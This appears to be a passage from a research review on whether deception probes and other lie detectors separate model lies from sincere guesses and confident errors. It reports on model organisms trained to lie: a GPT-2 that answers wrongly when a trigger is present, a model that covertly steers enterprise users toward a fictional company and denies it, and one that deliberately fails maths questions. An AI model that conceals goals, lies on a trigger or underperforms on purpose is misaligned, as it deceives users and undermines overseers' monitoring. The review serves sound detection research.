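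Many of these organisms are built from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without special training. The standard model wrongly answered yes to four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives, including whether it had a hidden objective. It also reported having four of the organisms' behaviours, none of which it had learned, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two ordinary Qwen models.

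The tests therefore end up including uncertain claims that are mislabelled as lies. If a model has no settled belief about its own behaviour, its denial of that behaviour is closer to confabulation than to lying. A detector is then right not to flag the denial, but the test counts this as a miss. Such mislabelling may partly explain some of the poor results on earlier model organisms, including those in Liars' Bench.

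### Honest replies that trigger detectors

Probes like Apollo's often wrongly flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on a related classifier that flagged most lies but also many statements that weren't lies. The classifier seemed to separate recalling a fact from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Guessing isn't recalling a fact either, so such a detector would probably flag guesses too.

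On the part of MASK that deals with well-known facts, the standard probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.374). Training it with prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average rose from 0.689 to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best prompts for each dataset after seeing the results, but only to 0.721 for a single probe they had chosen beforehand. They report one AUROC per dataset, which pools any honest mistakes with correct answers.

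Cooney and colleagues come closest to testing ignorance separately in some of their control questions. They asked model organisms with a secret about the user's gender whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, and the models could truthfully say that they didn't. The honest group therefore includes sincere admissions of ignorance but not guesses, and the results don't show separately how often a detector flagged the admissions.

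Training a detector can also hide the problem. Did-You-Lie discarded replies in which an honest model wrongly confessed to lying. This was reasonable, because false confessions would interfere with training the probe. But a model may be more likely to confess wrongly when it was unsure of its answer, and the probe then never learns from those cases.

### Beliefs that change with the persona

Filtering by known answers assumes that a belief expressed under a neutral prompt still holds when the model lies. Role-play puts this in doubt.

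In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probes shifted in the same direction. A monitor that relied on such a probe could therefore score a statement as believed even though the same model rejects it without the persona.

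However, what the truth probes detect seems to accompany the model's answers without controlling them much. When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the hidden states, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by at most 13%. A probe at the position of the answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a smaller shift in the same direction. They used 15 historical personas, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, and compared falsehoods the persona would have believed with falsehoods it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Prompts changed what the model said but moved the probe readings only a little towards "true". Still, for all 15 personas, the falsehoods the persona would have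 believed scored higher than those it would have rejected.

Training can produce larger changes. On a scale where 0 is the model's average reading for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the reading for the persona's falsehoods by 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised it by 0.12. When challenged, the fine-tuned model maintained these claims 14% of the time and the character-trained model 62%. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* adds that probes may work less well as a model moves away from its usual assistant persona.

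Some prompts may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped the characters in MASK when told that it could stop role-playing. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, its false claim about its identity was sincere, but a test based on its usual answer would classify the claim as a lie.

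The filter mostly keeps questions on which the model's belief is firm. Dies and colleagues challenged a model in conversation and found that its less stable beliefs shifted more, so a persona may well shift uncertain claims more than these experiments suggest.

### What the scores allow one to conclude about guesses

These tests measure how well a detector separates statements that contradict a model's usual answers from statements that agree with them. They can't be used to estimate how often the detector flags a sincere guess.

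The earlier example had 1,000 statements, of which 890 were believed truths, 100 were guesses and 10 were lies. At the corrected rates for Apollo's probe, a monitor would flag about 9 of the believed truths and 7 of the lies. It could flag any number of the guesses and still match the published rates. Lies could therefore make up anywhere from 6% of its flags, if it flagged every guess, to 45%, if it flagged none.

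The evidence is mixed on how many guesses the probe would flag. Its sensitivity to the wording of its training prompts suggests that it detects intent, in which case it would flag few. But it also raises false alarms on fiction, which suggests that it detects the absence of ordinary recall and would flag many. The drop in accuracy on trained liars doesn't help decide between these interpretations, because it concerns responses counted as missed lies, some of which may not have been lies.

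Researchers could settle much of this with data they already produce. Cooney and colleagues identified the questions each model gets wrong under a neutral prompt and left them out of their trivia test. Running the same detectors on those wrong answers, as a third group alongside the lies and the correct answers, would show how often the detectors flag honest mistakes as lies. Asking each question several times would then roughly separate confident errors from guesses.

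## Same words, different knowledge: tests that separate lying from not knowing

Most published tests of lie detectors leave out sincere guesses, but a few experiments compare lying with some form of not knowing. The strictest keep the reply the same and vary what the model knows, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising how lies are worded.

### Probes and outputs that disagree

By 2023, researchers had noticed that a probe could classify a statement correctly when the model's answer was wrong, and some described this as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined these disagreements. In one example, the model's output favoured "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its hidden states favoured "no".

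One study compared the outputs of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with probes of their internal states. It used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). The study called a disagreement between output and probe "confabulation" if the output was confident and wrong while the probe was unsure, and "deception" if both were confident but only the probe was right. "Heterogeneity" meant that the probe and the output did well on different questions.

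| Dataset | Model | Output correct | Probe correct | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and cases where the output was right and the probe wrong were nearly as common as the reverse. Only CREAK had many "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors. The outputs on CREAK were close to guessing, so the prompt may have failed to elicit what the models had learned. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially.

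The paper attributes much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Taking a weighted average of the probe and the model's outputs improved on the probe alone in four of six cases, so the outputs contained information that the probe had missed. This counts against treating a probe as a readout of what the model "really" believes.

The researchers' "confabulation" category is broader than its name suggests, since a weak probe may give an uncertain result even when the model has an answer. When the model has no answer, the category still doesn't separate confabulations from bluffs, because the researchers didn't test whether the model could use its own uncertainty. The experiment also gave the models no reason to lie, so the scarcity of deception is weak evidence about how current models behave under pressure.

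### A denial that is sometimes a lie

In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model has to say only whether it knows the answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer, and honest otherwise. A second language model that reads only the text can't tell the two cases apart.

In the dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A program that flagged every denial as a lie would therefore catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 7% of the honest replies, for an AUROC of 0.916, without measuring what the model knows. A program that treated every denial as honest and every other reply as a lie would score 0.084.

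The benchmark's standard deception probe scored 0.12, close to the second program's score. It had probably learned to associate "I don't know" with honest speakers. That probe reads layer 20 of 80. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936, close to the first program's score. Neither score is good evidence that a probe detects what the model knows.

They ran into the same problem with a detector of their own. They built it by having models play four characters who know things and deny it, as well as six honest characters, then taking the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on the dataset. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

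### Building a direction for knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues then built a detector without using any lies that a model had told:

1. The AI model Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about private, unrecorded details of real places.
2. The researchers put each question into the benchmark's own template, with four options and a request to say only whether the model knows the answer.
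3. They wrote the reply themselves. Every question got the same denial, in two slightly different wordings, which made 240 examples.
4. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each denial and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

direction = mean(answerable questions) − mean(unanswerable questions)

Both groups contain the same denials, so their wording can't produce the difference. A denial that scores high on this direction resembles a denial of something the model knows.

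The main test included only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials, and the knowledge direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.793 (95% interval 0.728 to 0.852).

The relevant baseline is higher than 0.5 because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so even an arbitrary direction in the hidden states can partly separate them. The researchers tried 1,000 random directions and counted a result as meaningful only if it beat about 97.5% of them.

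| Model | Lies | Honest denials | Knowledge direction | Level to beat | Deception probe at the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 112 | 0.793 | 0.733 | 0.779 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 494 | 729 | 0.840 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 | 128 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.543 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 | 85 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.481 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma. Mistral's result is the most convincing because its sample was the largest and the direction clearly outperformed the ordinary probe. On Llama, the direction and the probe were statistically indistinguishable. Gemma's 34 lies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and its replies shared only their opening sentence. When the researchers included Gemma's denials in any wording, the direction ranked them the wrong way round, scoring 0.378.

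Signal detection theory predicts that a monitor of support should score near 0.5 on identical denials. In the last column, the probes on Qwen and Gemma fit this prediction. Those on Llama and Mistral scored somewhat higher, so they must pick up either knowledge or some difference between the questions.

### Knowledge or kind of question

A text classifier can tell the two sets of training questions apart 95% of the time without using a model's hidden states. The direction could therefore represent the type of question instead of the model's knowledge. The researchers had Claude write new questions in matched pairs, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 86%. The direction from these questions was almost identical to the old one and scored 0.796 on Llama. However, 86% is still far above chance, and the researchers tested both directions on the same replies.

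Questions that nobody can answer also involve a special kind of ignorance. A model might recognise that a question asks for an unrecorded detail without trying to recall it, much as people know without searching their memory that they can't name a stranger's blood type.

All the hazardous questions are meant to have answers, including those the model honestly said it couldn't answer. A direction that represented only whether a question is answerable in principle should therefore fail to separate those questions from the ones the model could answer. The direction did separate them on Llama and Mistral, which makes it more likely that it has something to do with the model's own knowledge. However, the questions the model could answer may also be easier or on more familiar topics.

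Wrong answer labels may hide some of the signal. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the question bank, and it judged 20% of the official answers wrong and another 10% of the questions ambiguous or without a correct option. If a model knows the right answer to a wrongly marked question but pretends not to, a check against the official answer would record it as ignorant and count its denial as honest.

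A small steering experiment offers some causal evidence. When Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the knowledge direction from Llama's hidden states, the model's denials of knowing the answer rose from 5% to 70%, yet it still gave the answers when asked for them. Subtracting random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points. The knowledge direction therefore seems to influence what the model reports about its knowledge without removing the knowledge, which fits the partial separation of recall and judgment in Qwen. However, adding the direction had no usable effect, and steering didn't work on general-knowledge questions. The experiment also used only a handful of questions, so it needs repeating on more.

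The researchers also tested the direction on the fine-tuned models that deny knowing the user's gender, where the lies and the honest replies are both denials. It scored 0.861 on Llama, where the level to beat was 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral. Mistral's result was the worst on this test, though it was the best on hazardous questions.

### Strict cut-offs and combined scores

An AUROC of 0.793 is too low for a usable alarm. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 1% of honest denials would catch about 12% of the feigned ones. Because there are only 112 honest denials, that cut-off depends on roughly one reply.

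Al Zami and colleagues measured detection at strict cut-offs across each model's benchmark datasets, which include many lies that aren't denials. They also added the knowledge direction to a broad deception direction, built by comparing 12 deceptive characters with 13 honest ones. This is the closest anyone has come to testing a two-score monitor on real models. The table shows the average share of lies caught when 1% of each dataset's honest answers are flagged.

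| Detector | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deception probe | 32% | 2% | 13% | 28% |
| Role-play direction | 47% | 2% | 14% | 43% |
| Knowledge direction | 21% | 2% | 21% | 7% |
| Role-play and knowledge, added | 38% | 3% | 23% | 30% |

Adding the knowledge score helped on Mistral but hurt on Llama and Gemma. On Llama's identical denials, the sum scored 0.787, no better than the knowledge direction alone. In a public lie-detection competition, the sum would have placed 16th of 30, while an ordinary probe at the same depth would have placed 5th.

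Adding the scores together may explain part of this. Unlike the two-score rule in the signal detection example, a sum doesn't require a statement to look both disbelieved and known, so a high knowledge score alone can push an honest answer over the threshold. Knowing the answer makes a denial suspicious, but not a correct answer like "Graz". At the benchmark's fixed threshold on Llama, the knowledge direction flagged 23% of honest answers, compared with 3% for the role-play direction and 7% for the sum.

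A better design would probably treat denials and assertions differently. A high knowledge score would be enough to raise suspicion about a denial, but for an assertion it would only confirm a flag that the deception score had already raised. The researchers did not test such a rule, and the knowledge score may be too weak for it to work.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI compared two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. After removing the models' written reasoning, they found that their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At their threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials as lies.

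Two separately trained models may differ in ways unrelated to lying. A more controlled comparison uses a single model organism, trained to steer people towards renting processors from a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It has this goal only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For users marked as free, it behaves like the original model. The weights are the same in both cases, and only one line of the prompt differs.

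At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free-tier ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. The goal is stored in the weights in both cases, so the probe evidently doesn't respond to everything stored there.

The free-tier denials about Bird Labs still tended to score above the organism's honest denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745, even though none of these replies was a lie. The difference might come from a faint trace of the goal or from the subject of the question. If subject matter alone can produce an AUROC of 0.745, then the knowledge direction's 0.793 on denials that follow different questions is less impressive than it looks.

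For the other seven organisms, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.94 on four, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails maths questions. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies across all eight organisms. Asking the organism whether it had responded truthfully, then comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", gave a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908.

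### Why these probes did better

Seven of the eight organisms come from Cooney and colleagues, whose best probe, Did-You-Lie, had a median AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. In the closest comparison, the new probe scored 0.94. Part of the gain comes from using six layers and every token of the final exchange, whereas Did-You-Lie uses one token at one layer. Simple probes trained on the new probe's data scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer.

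The remaining gain could come from the training data. Did-You-Lie was trained on answers about which country a city is in, whereas the FIBS dataset has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including deception games, pressure to lie and misreported tool results. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the training data from that of other differences, such as the questions they asked.

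The comparison slightly favors the new probe, because the 0.94 comes from hidden states computed with the model's written reasoning in its context, and both studies kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the goal. The median on the same seven organisms was 0.90 with the reasoning removed and a question about truthfulness added, so most of the improvement remains.

These organisms also hold unusually clear beliefs. The Bird Labs organism stated its goal in its reasoning on nearly every enterprise question. The maths organism tended to reason that it was "trained to" underperform, which may be a weaker belief. When the researchers placed an example of it deliberately failing earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The probe seems to work best when the relevant belief is active in the conversation, and a half-formed belief about an obscure birthplace may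 never be active.

The results don't extend to uncertain facts. FIBS consists mainly of falsehoods that contradict common knowledge or something stated earlier in the conversation. A test on exam questions comes nearer to ordinary facts, but the researchers kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten attempts. They then told the model that the answer key said something else, and counted its answer as deceptive if it followed the key instead of its earlier choice. The main probe detected these answers almost perfectly in Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

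Requiring ten identical answers is a stricter check than MASK's three, but a small model might still pick option C every time because it tends to pick C. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the main probe and one other flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers. Some of those false alarms might be consistent guesses, although a threshold that doesn't suit small models would also cause false alarms.

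### A model that is wrong without lying

A lie is usually false, so a detector might respond to falsehood instead of lying. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) controls for this by comparing a liar with a "naive liar". The liar is a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned to answer simple questions correctly unless the prompt contains a trigger, in which case it answers wrongly. The naive liar is another copy that learned only the wrong answers. It gives the same false reply as the triggered liar, but its reply is a confident error instead of a lie.

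The experiment measures how many independent directions the hidden states use. For each layer, Nyoma puts the hidden states of all the tokens into a matrix and calculates its singular values σ, which give the strength of each independent direction, from strongest to weakest. Then

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

A high value means much of the activity lies outside the eight strongest directions, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of conflict between the stored truth and the spoken falsehood. In the smaller GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the value averaged 0.165 for lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. A model three times as large showed almost the same pattern.

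The trigger is a serious problem for this interpretation, because only the lying condition contained it and the two conditions without it scored almost the same. A 12-token prompt has at most 12 nonzero singular values, so at most four remain after the top eight. Two extra tokens would raise that limit to six. Nyoma later tested the effect of prompt length on a different model by padding honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens, and lies still scored higher on all 20 facts. But repeated tokens probably have similar hidden states, so this padding would add fewer new directions than ordinary words.

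Nyoma also tested three models that had received no special training, using 18, 40 and 34 facts. Each model answered a question honestly and then lied about the same fact in a role-play. The lie had the higher residual rank every time. For the two larger models, Nyoma added a group of genuine mistakes:

| Model | Honest answers | Genuine mistakes | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
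| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

The mistakes fall about 36% and 44% of the way from honest answers to lies. A monitor that measured support would also place guesses between honest answers and lies, although these mistakes presumably include confident errors too. On Phi-3, every mistake scored lower than every lie. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, mistakes also scored higher than honest answers, and Nyoma accepts that residual rank partly tracks uncertainty there.

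An intervention on that model hints at a similar overlap. Adding the difference between lying and honest hidden states produced no plausible lies in eight attempts. At moderate strength, it made the model say it wasn't sure.

To separate lying from error, Huan and colleagues switched off the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal most reduced instructed lying. With 12 of the 1,024 heads off, the model gave false answers when told to lie about as rarely as it did without that instruction. Instructed lying therefore seems to depend on a few components that ordinary mistakes don't need. But the model normally got these questions wrong less than 10% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show what those heads do when the model is guessing.

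### The missing comparison

Each of these designs controls for something that the others leave open.

| Comparison | Same wording | Same questions | Same model | Compared with lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Zami and colleagues, identical denials | Yes | No | Yes | Sincere ignorance |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, two organisms | Similar | Same hidden goal | No | True denials |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, customer tiers | Similar | Same hidden goal | Yes | True denials |
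| Nyoma, naive liar | Yes | Yes | No | Confident errors |
| Nyoma, untrained models | No | No | Yes | Mistakes of any kind |

No row isolates sincere guesses that a model states as facts. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, comes near. It ran Apollo's deception probes on harmless falsehoods, including some from characters with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant. The probes often raised false alarms across these tests, but the ignorance was the character's, not the model's.

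*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a behavioural test, asking a model after a conversation which of its statements it had believed were false. It treats the false claims that the model admits it disbelieved as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the remaining false claims as an upper bound on hallucination. Both bounds depend on the model reporting its past beliefs accurately. If the model reported a wrong guess as a lie, the lower bound would be invalid, and if it denied having lied, the upper bound would be inflated.

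The missing experiment would compare lies, guesses and confident errors on the same questions. Researchers could invent several hundred composers and teach three copies of a model about their music, so that every name is familiar. They would also teach the first copy that one composer was born in Graz and train it to conceal this. They would teach the second that she was born in Vienna, and the third nothing about her birthplace. When all three answer "Vienna", the first is lying, the second is making a confident error, and the third is guessing.

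The copies would need to swap roles from one group of composers to the next. Each copy would then lie about some composers, be wrong about others and guess about the rest, so differences in scores could not be due to the question or the copy. The researchers would set the detector's threshold using true answers the copies had learned, and report false alarm rates separately for guesses and confident errors. Warning the copies that wrong answers will be penalised could help separate bluffs from confabulations.

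Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent guesses.
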